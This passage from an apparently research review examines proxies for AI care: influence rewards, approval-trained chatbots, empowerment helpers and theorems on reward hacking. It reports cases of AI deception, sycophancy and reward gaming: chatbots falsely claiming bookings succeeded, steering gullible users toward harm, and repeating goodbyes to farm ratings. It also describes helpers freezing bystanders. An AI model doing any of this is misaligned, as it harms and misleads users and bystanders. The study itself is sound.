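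Experiments also suggest this. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) gave agents a reward that rises with other agents' payoffs as well as their own, and rises further when the payoffs are equal. In both Cleanup and Harvest, these agents collected more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared it more evenly. They also used expected future payoffs, whereas Hughes and colleagues used past ones, so the shape of the reward function may not explain all of the improvement.

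Dropping the concern for equality altogether would also stop the helper from destroying things, but it can leave some agents badly off. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own score plus a share of everyone else's, the totals rose in both games. In Cleanup, however, every solution that scored above 20 left at least one agent with a score of zero or less.

None of these functions protects the woman from flattery. Persuading her that a cold room is pleasant would raise her reported comfort, which would increase the product just as it would shrink a gap.

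### How the influence reward works

An influence reward ignores payoffs and looks at what the other agent does. Jaques and colleagues compare two predictions of a partner's next action. One takes into account what the influencer has just done. The other averages over everything the influencer might have done, weighted by how likely it was to do each thing. The influencer's reward is the distance between them:

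$$c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a} p(a^j \mid \tilde a, s)\,p(\tilde a \mid s)\Big].$$

In this formula, $a^k$ is the influencer's action, $a^j$ is the partner's, $\tilde a$ runs over the influencer's possible actions, and $s$ is the situation. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With several partners, the influencer adds up the distances. It also receives its ordinary score from the game, and the designer chooses how to weight the two rewards.

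Averaged over the influencer's own choices, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

$$\sum_{a^k} p(a^k \mid s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(a^j \mid a^k, s)\,\big\|\,p(a^j \mid s)\big] = I(A^k; A^j \mid s).$$

Effective empowerment applies the same measure to a person's own actions.

If an influencer goes left or right with equal probability and its partner always copies it, the partner is certain to go left once the influencer has gone left. Averaged over the influencer's options, the partner goes left with probability 0.5. The divergence is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit, whichever way the influencer goes.

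The influence reward doesn't depend on what happens to the partner. The influencer earns 1 bit whether copying leads the partner to an apple or into the path of a fining beam that takes away 50 points. It would also earn 1 bit if the partner always did the opposite, and zero if the partner ignored it.

The formula can also reward reliable help less than erratic help. Suppose the old woman goes for a walk if the robot reminds her and stays in if it doesn't. A robot that reminds her every morning earns no influence reward, because its action never differs from the average of its possible actions. If it reminds her on nine mornings out of ten, it earns $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 bits, for each reminder and $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or about 3.3 bits, when it keeps quiet and she stays in. The average reward is highest, at 1 bit, when the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide. Most people would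 call the robot that reminds her every morning the most caring of the three.

### What the influencers learned

Jaques and colleagues tried three versions of the influence reward. In the basic one, influencers act before their partners and can calculate the reward from the partners' actual policies. In another, agents send each other symbols, and an agent earns the reward when its symbol changes what a listener does next. In the last, each agent trains a model to predict the others and estimates its influence from that model, so it doesn't need access to their policies.

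| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game score only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat the ordinary learners in both games. None beat inequity aversion in both, but at least one did in each game. Unlike inequity-averse agents, the influencers didn't need to see other agents' scores.

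In one Cleanup run, a single influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Its partners could see it move even when they couldn't see the apple, so they could infer that there was food in that direction. When it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. The influencer earned its reward because the others had a reason to watch it. Jaques and colleagues compare this behavior to the dance that honeybees use to direct each other to flowers.

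They also built a small test in which one agent starts out locked in a box. Another agent can open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. An ordinary learner never opened the box, while an influencer opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. Letting an agent out has a large effect on what it does next, but locking one in would too, and the test offered no way to do that.

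Later results give reason to be careful with all these scores. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested both rewards again alongside their own method. In Cleanup, ordinary learners scored 484, inequity-averse agents 432 and influencers 554. In Harvest, they scored 622, 495 and 476 respectively, so both rewards did worse than no extra reward.

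Unlike the original experiments, the re-run used a newer learning algorithm with untuned settings in Cleanup, and four agents instead of five in Harvest. Its inequity scores are for guilty agents, although envy had worked in Harvest, so it provides little evidence about envy. It does suggest that the benefits of both rewards depend heavily on the learning method used with them.

### Was influence ever a measure of care?

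Jaques and colleagues introduced the influence reward to get coordination and communication. They argue that agents need influence to work together. For example, two robots carrying a table must respond to each other's movements. They come closest to care when they suggest, as future work, that an agent could simulate how its actions affect another agent's expected reward. They call this a form of "empathy", but it would be a different objective from the influence reward.

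Other researchers describe the influence reward in similar terms. Shah and colleagues note that the influencer earns its reward whether or not the influence benefits anyone. In their own method, a designer chooses whose empowerment an agent should raise, and they point out that the influence reward includes no such choice. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi class influence with curiosity and empowerment as "self-preferencing", and put envy, guilt and empathy in a separate group of social emotions. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a related reward to help teams explore. They describe an agent with influence over another as able to "take control" of it, but their agents share one score, so none can gain at a teammate's expense.

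Influence can also serve an agent that cares only about itself. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) argues that actively influencing others is a more robust way to get cooperation than behaving well and hoping that they do too. An agent that only behaves well has no way to influence one that exploits it, which was the problem with the guilty agents in Cleanup. On this account, what influence does for the other agent depends on who is using it and why.

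This makes the influence reward a poor test of the common-cause view. On that view, objectives about something else, such as a person's options or her goals, turn out to reward control over her. The influence reward is designed to reward control, so a failure caused by rewarding control would show only that the objective works as designed. The influence reward is more useful as a comparison case, because it gives agents the most direct incentive to control others, and in these games they mostly responded by making themselves useful.

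*PIMAEX* (2025) proposes a repair that takes the partner's welfare into account, using a reward term that multiplies an agent's influence on a partner by the partner's own reward. With the partner that copies, leading it to an apple now earns the agent 1 and leading it into a fine earns −50. The term's sign flips when the partner does something the agent had made less likely, so the agent gains if the partner goes against its lead and comes to harm. The repair also depends on a measure of the partner's payoff. If that measure were the woman's reported comfort, the robot would again have a reason to influence her reports.

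### Partners who can ignore a signal

Jaques and colleagues suggest that influence through symbols turned out to be helpful because nothing forces a listener to act on a symbol. The listener chooses its actions to increase its own score, so it learns to respond only to symbols that help it get apples. A speaker can therefore gain influence only by sending useful symbols.

Their data fit this account. Listeners didn't always follow the speakers, and a speaker's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, the agents that others influenced most tended to score highest, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

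The correlation can't establish that listening caused the higher scores, because some settings produce better learners, and a better learner might both respond to symbols and collect more apples. The link is also weak in Harvest, where a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. But the argument has other support, because a listener that kept losing apples by following a symbol would, with enough practice, stop following it.

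It matters how much practice the listener has had with the speaker. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents meet repeatedly, so listeners learn to ignore a speaker that sends unreliable symbols, and that this may not hold when agents meet only once. A false storm warning from the household robot would work on the woman the first time. It might keep working for a long time if she never went out to check.

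The argument also applies only to messages. An agent can ignore a message, but it can't refuse a fine or walk through another agent blocking its way. The basic version of the reward is for influence through actions, where this protection is missing. Agents trained with that version also did well, so the freedom to ignore messages can't be the whole explanation. In both games, each influencer earned part of its reward from apples, which gave it a stake in the shared orchard.

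Where the protection exists, it comes from the listener. The speaker's reward is unchanged and would be just as high for misleading a listener who couldn't tell. Good results in the games therefore reflect the partners as much as the objective. Those partners had a great deal of practice, and their goal was always to collect apples, because the designers had fixed how they were scored before play began. An influencer could change what a partner expected and did, but not its goal. The old woman's wishes are not fixed in this way, and a robot that talked her out of wanting to go for walks would earn its influence reward every time its talk kept her at home.

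## Have systems trained on people's approval learned to influence those people?

Companies already train chatbots on their users' reactions, so chatbots offer a practical test of whether a helper learns to influence the people who reward it. These chatbots are rewarded for approval, which a user gives by pressing a thumbs-up button or leaving a heart. Of the four care proxies (options, inferred goals, payoffs and actions), approval is closest to inferred goals, because a developer who counts thumbs-ups is also trying to learn what people want from what they do. But approval is a separate measure, so the evidence bears on the four proxies only by analogy. For example, compliments can win a chatbot approval, but they would not increase the reward of a robot scored on the number of rooms the old woman can reach.

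Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she still needs her walking frame, and it gets a high rating for saying no. The answer may have convinced her, and her new belief may have made her happier with the chatbot. The chatbot may instead have picked up signs that she would reward an answer most users would mark down. Or it may give everyone agreeable answers because raters like them. She could fall over in all three cases, but the chatbot gains by changing her only if her new belief raises the rating.

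Researchers need different kinds of evidence to tell these explanations apart. They have to compare people who received different answers to find out whether the answers change people. To find out whether a system targets susceptible people, they have to compare the answers it gives them with the answers it gives others.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled experiment. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model with safety training, on ratings from other language models, which played the users and scored each answer from 1 to 10. They adjusted the chatbot towards its answers in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from those in the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with new conversations.

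The conversations began from 128,000 different openings in four settings. The design makes it possible to classify the settings by whether the chatbot had to change the user, though Williams and colleagues don't do so.

| Setting | What won approval | Did the user have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish the user already had | No |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | No |
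| Booking a ticket | Hiding an error the user couldn't see | Yes, in what the user believed |
| Advice on a risky choice | Getting the user to take the risk | Yes, in what the user did |

When every simulated user rewarded such answers, harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings within a few rounds of training. In the personal and political settings, the user already had the wish or opinion, so the chatbot only had to agree with it to be rewarded. The narrow reading of the common-cause view requires the chatbot to shape the user's wishes or opinions, so it doesn't cover these two settings.

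It does cover the booking setting. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about an error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. If users had known about the error anyway, the lie would presumably have earned lower ratings, so the chatbot had an instrumental control incentive on their beliefs. In the advice setting, the trained chatbot made users much more likely to take the harmful action. However, the researchers had arranged for the action to turn out well and raise the user's later ratings, a setup they acknowledge is unrealistic.

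Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They avoid the word "tampering" because it suggests a deeper, more lasting change, such as one in someone's values.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people with a serious problem probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for making it worse. The researchers therefore divided the users in the personal setting into two groups. Background notes described one group, the susceptible users, as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other group as independent. Only the susceptible users rewarded harmful answers. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to give them harmful answers while treating the others appropriately.

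As a rough calculation, suppose a harmful answer raises a susceptible user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. The answer then raises the chatbot's expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A note calling the user gullible could easily be such a clue.

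The chatbot can identify susceptible users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, it learned to go by favourite colour when that was the only difference between the groups' notes. When the openings were identical, it had to work out a user's type during the conversation and often got it wrong. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

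These tests provide clear evidence that training on approval can teach a system to find susceptible people. They could not show whether such a system also makes people susceptible, because the researchers fixed each simulated user's type in advance.

### What the attempted fixes did

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Those tests were already a poor guide to the harm, since the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as it had before training.

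The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the filter often missed. Discouraging people is closer to shaping their goals than lying about a booking is, because it tries to change what they want.

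When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, but a chatbot's expressions of concern are still only weak evidence that it cares.

The same harmful behaviours emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't significantly increase the harm, although the dynamic-reward model predicts more influence when a helper plans further ahead. None of these experiments involved real users.

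### Hearts and thumbs from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained chatbots on real reactions from users of the company's chatbot, who can attach a heart to an answer. They built a model to predict whether an answer would get a heart and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots that differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts, and collected at least a million prompts for each.

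| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 0.72% | none |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 2.8% | −16% |

The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye again and again to someone who was still typing, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Exploiting this correlation doesn't depend on changing anyone's goals or beliefs, so the behaviour fits the general-proxy view better than the common-cause view.

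The chatbots also became more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Because Han and colleagues assigned users at random, we know the training caused the increase. But they didn't measure what users believed or did afterwards, so we can't tell whether the new tone changed people, appealed to a susceptible minority or pleased everyone a little more.

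In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

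Approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. A company that used approval to choose between finished models could therefore end up with a flattering chatbot even if it never trained on approval.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the incident doesn't show how much the new reward contributed. The company says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Its account contains no measurements of whether the update changed users' beliefs or behaviour.

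### Who's in Charge?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of influence in everyday use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked.

The study measures "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. This is unrelated to measures that count bits or reachable rooms. One language model screened out conversations where disempowerment was irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of human labels. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a "moderate"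 that should have been "severe" would pass.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports potential for severe distortion of beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and of actions in about 1 in 6,000. Relationships and lifestyle was the riskiest topic, with moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of those conversations. Signs of actual distortion were rare. Someone appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it in about 0.048% of all conversations, and to have taken an action they regretted or that went against their values in 0.018%.

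Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, often with regret, but stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The old woman might likewise be pleased with the chatbot as long as she believed she could do without her frame.

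These ratings can't show that the chatbot gained approval by changing anyone. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also be unusual. In most of the flagged conversations, users had asked for the verdicts or ready-made messages they received, so the high ratings might reflect what they already wanted.

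Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward used to train chatbots would favour disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers, and a preference model picked the one it scored highest for each prompt. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it didn't simply predict thumbs-ups. Letting it choose from more answers made little difference to how often the chosen answer was disempowering. This reward therefore gave a chatbot little incentive to disempower people, but it didn't discourage disempowerment either.

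### What flattery does to a person

Randomised experiments can test whether flattery changes people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. They randomly assigned people to either a flattering chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, or one that didn't flatter. In a companion experiment, 804 people read about an imagined conflict and a single answer to it.

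| Difference on a seven-point scale, flattering minus non-flattering | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. These effects hardly changed after controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, which suggests that flattery affects more than a susceptible few. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. Again, a single interaction with the flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

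The figures compare the two chatbots with each other, so part of the difference may come from the non-flattering chatbot persuading people they were wrong. The figures are also based on what people said they would do, and someone who says she won't apologise may do so the next day.

Some users notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had detected flattery by giving the chatbot deliberately bad ideas or comparing its answers with those of other chatbots. But users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often looked for affirmation. This suggests that some people are more receptive to flattery to begin with, although people who discuss it on a forum are not a random sample.

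In the apple games, listeners learned with practice to ignore speakers whose symbols didn't help them. Chatbot users may not learn to ignore unhelpful chatbots as reliably. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Those who felt that chatbots had made them more capable tended to keep using them despite serious errors. One business owner kept using chatbots after one promised her a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. She may have been right that they were worth using overall, but the researchers relied on people's own accounts and caution that feeling more capable may not mean being more capable.

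### A means to approval or a side effect?

Flattery can both change people and win their approval, but the change may not be what wins the approval. If the old woman approves simply because she enjoys hearing that she is steady on her feet, her new confidence is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether changing people was what won their approval. They also designed their chatbot to flatter, so their results don't show what it would have learned from participants' approval.

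If flattery makes a person more trusting, she may come back more often and rate later answers more generously. A system trained on those ratings would then be rewarded for changing her. The participants' greater willingness to return makes this plausible, but the experiments didn't track them in later conversations.

Testing this would require training a chatbot on real people's approval over repeated conversations, tracking their beliefs, and checking whether the ratings still rose when those beliefs stayed the same. Williams and colleagues say they didn't use real people because repeatedly deploying their chatbots and collecting feedback would have been very costly and might have raised ethical problems.

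## Which failures remain when the helped agent's goals and behaviour are fixed?

A programmer can hold a simulated person's goals and habits constant, though no researcher can do the equivalent with a real person's beliefs while a chatbot trains on her approval. The helper in such a simulation cannot shape those goals and habits, so any failure that remains needs another explanation. Many failures remain, and they make up most of the case for the two rival views.

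### A user, a bystander and some boxes

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes simulations on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, score a point on arrival and get a new goal elsewhere. Both follow fixed planners that look for the shortest path, and only the helper learns.

One version rewards the helper for the user's empowerment. The other, which the researchers call goal inference, rewards it according to how likely the user is to reach the goal. According to the appendix, this second helper can see the goal, so it can't infer the goal wrongly or steer its own inference. The first helper can't gain reward from the user's habits either, because the program that estimates empowerment ignores them. The program tries each possible first step, has everyone move at random for two more steps, and calculates how much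 the first step reveals about where the user ends up.

The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. After training the helper, they compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been alongside a helper that acted at random. If the trained helper left the bystander with less, they counted the layout as a case of disempowerment.

| What the helper can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's goal |
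|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The gaps between the two objectives are small enough to be chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. Under the paper's definition, even a tiny loss counts, so if a trained helper and a random one differed only by luck, the trained one would come out worse in about half the layouts. Figures near 50% are therefore weak evidence on their own, but luck can't explain the 96%.

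The researchers also watched the helpers in some of the worst layouts. A helper that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. A helper that could do both arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, which the helper never moved because the user never had a reason to go there. This counted as disempowerment because the baseline was a helper that acted at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. It would not have counted if the baseline had been a helper that did nothing.

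Suppose some actions help the user but harm the bystander by at least $\delta_B$ each, and the trained helper chooses them more often than the random one, by a total of $\eta$. According to a theorem in the paper, the bystander loses overall if $\eta\delta_B$ is greater than anything the bystander gains in other ways. This holds even if the user's goals and habits don't change.

### Why the power to freeze divides the objectives

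In the last row of the table, the helper can freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. The goal helper did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers measure empowerment over three steps, so a just-frozen bystander should have almost none.

One possible explanation is that the bystander's movements interfere with the user's progress, and freezing the bystander removes the interference. The empowerment helper would have less reason to freeze anyone because its reward assumes that the bystander will move at random. If this hypothesis is correct, the empowerment helper spares the bystander only because its estimate uses a shortcut. A better estimate, which predicted the bystander's real route, could bring back the incentive to freeze the bystander.

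On this hypothesis, the helper freezes the bystander as a means to its reward, so the bystander's loss would be more than a side effect. Freezing is a form of control, but the common-cause view concerns control over the helped agent's measured state. Here the helper controls the bystander, whose state its reward doesn't measure.

### Counting the bystander as well

The researchers also tried rewarding the helper for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They tested this on 110 layouts in which an agent had to pick up a key before it could enter its goal. A helper rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

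According to the research, nobody knows how much weight a helper should give each person's interests, and the helper would need to know what every bystander can do. An old woman's family, for example, might not want a robot that gave the neighbours' convenience as much weight as hers.

Two results suggest that the bystander suffers because the objective leaves the bystander out. The goal helper was rewarded for progress towards a goal the user really had, so it could not earn reward without benefiting the user. It still disempowered bystanders in 96% of layouts when it could freeze them. The helper with the joint objective still controlled the user's options, but its objective also counted the bystander, and it often helped the bystander. These cases still fit the common-cause view on its broad reading, since all these helpers control the user's situation.

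They also count against treating bystander harm as a fault specific to empowerment, because rewarding the user's goal did at least as much damage in every row of the table. This failure therefore supports the general-proxy view better than the proxy-specific view.

### Misreading a person who does not change

A helper that pursues inferred goals can fail the person it helps without influencing her at all. Even if a robot knew exactly what the old woman would do in every possible situation, it could not work out what she wants from that knowledge alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

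A person can be modelled as a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. The robot knows only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. If she goes to the kitchen every afternoon, she may want to be there and be good at getting what she wants, she may want nothing and go anyway, or she may hate the kitchen and reliably choose whatever she likes least. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer can't show which is true.

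People often settle such questions by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that favouring simplicity makes the problem worse. A short program can build each of those three accounts directly from her policy, whereas a realistic account of her biases takes more code. Even if the robot found the realistic account, reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward would give an account of about the same length in which she wants the opposite. These results are only partly formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language.

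People do manage to infer one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans share assumptions about what people want and how they make mistakes, and that a machine would need some of these assumptions too. Inverse planning already assumes that people make better choices more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random.

That assumption fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the woman wants to do her crossword every afternoon but, from long habit, walks to the kitchen first. In the earlier hall example, one step towards the kitchen multiplied the odds that she wanted tea by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the robot assumes her goal is the same each day, after three afternoons it puts the odds at about 400 to 1 that she wants tea. The robot would make this error even if it only watched her, so control over her can't be the cause.

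A list of candidate goals that omits the right one causes similar trouble. Du and colleagues gave their goal-inferring robot two candidates, neither of which was the simulated person's real goal. The person reached the real goal in 92% of trials when boxed into a corner and in 55% when boxed in at the centre of the grid, compared with 100% in both places when the list included the real goal. The researchers point out that a robot that switched to empowerment when the person got stuck would have moved the block off the goal.

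### Estimating empowerment

A helper that uses empowerment doesn't have to guess goals, but it does have to calculate empowerment. It can do this exactly in small problems where the effects of every action are known. The exact method becomes impractical when there are many possible states or the helper looks far ahead, so Du and colleagues had their copilot use the spread of end points from random flights.

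Spread can increase even when the number of options falls. Suppose four doors stand a metre apart along the woman's hall. Their positions have a variance of 1.25, and the choice among them is worth 2 bits. Two doors ten metres apart have a variance of 25, but the choice is worth only 1 bit. A robot rewarded for spread would prefer the two distant doors.

On the grid, the rough estimate did almost as well as the more careful one, with success rates of 99% in the corner and 100% in the centre. But the simulated person needed more steps, 8.79 instead of 5.24 in the corner, and the robot occasionally blocked the goal. The estimate is a proxy for empowerment, which is itself a proxy for care, and both substitutions introduce errors unrelated to changing the person.

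### What happens to everything the objective omits

The general-proxy view has some mathematical support. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value.

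Their first theorem shows that if a robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the robot could improve its score by lowering it a little and using the gain to raise an attribute the objective includes.

In one example, the designers of a recommender care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. When the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens if they reward any other pair.

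A second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. It requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this is too weak, because an omitted attribute may not have far to fall. Neth also objects that it is too strong, because it excludes any view that limits how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under those views too.

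Neth illustrates the first point with two attributes, $x$ and $y$, which could be the woman's comfort and her company. True value is $x + y$, and resources allow any combination for which $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, with neither below zero. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each. A robot that maximises comfort alone ends with about 4.25 of comfort and no company. True value falls by about 1.75 if she started with 3 of each, but rises by about 0.25 if she started with 2 of each.

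He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. For example, the omitted attribute might be the woman's neighbour. The condition then holds if trapping him in his flat would be worse overall than the present arrangement, however much she gained from it.

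The grid experiments fit this account only partly. The helper's objective omits the bystander's empowerment, which often fell. But in 73% of the layouts in the last row of the table, the helper rewarded for the user's empowerment left the bystander no worse off than a random helper did. The theorems assume that all attributes compete for the same resources, but in the grid, moving a box out of the user's way may also clear a path for the bystander.

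A proxy that includes everything the person values can still lead to bad outcomes if it weighs those things differently. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of a restaurant agent that has learned to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that if the frontier, where improving one attribute means reducing another, contains an outcome as bad as a given level, then some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome that bad. The theorem does not show that training is likely to produce such a proxy.

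Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent when that objective depends only on outcomes. Their lower bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is out of reach. They expect this bound to be impractically large in a complex environment.

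The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. A second version lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, but doesn't cover values that vary smoothly. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information can support a useful proxy if the agent optimises weakly enough. In the grids, disempowerment under the empowerment objective fell from 56% to 31% when the helper could move boxes from anywhere, so more powerful helpers did not always do more harm. This doesn't refute the result, because having more ways to act is not the same as optimising more strongly.

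### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy can never reduce what the designer actually wants. They call a true objective $J_1$ and a proxy $J_2$ hackable if there are two policies for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

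Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

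Even the first proxy becomes unsafe when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the robot cleans all three rooms with probability 0.45 and only the kitchen otherwise. This is worth 1.9 to the owner on average and scores 0.9 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1, so the worse policy now scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that proxies are typically hackable. If the robot can choose any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true objective does and those that rank them all equally, unless the true objective itself ranks all policies equally. If the robot has only a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

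The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no learning process would ever encounter it. They stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition based on a reference policy, such as the way an agent already behaves. A proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the reference policy leads to, but can diverge from it elsewhere. Capacity, the maximum form of empowerment, is similar in that it is a passable guide in ordinary situations but favours the board of useless switches.

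### What control over the person adds

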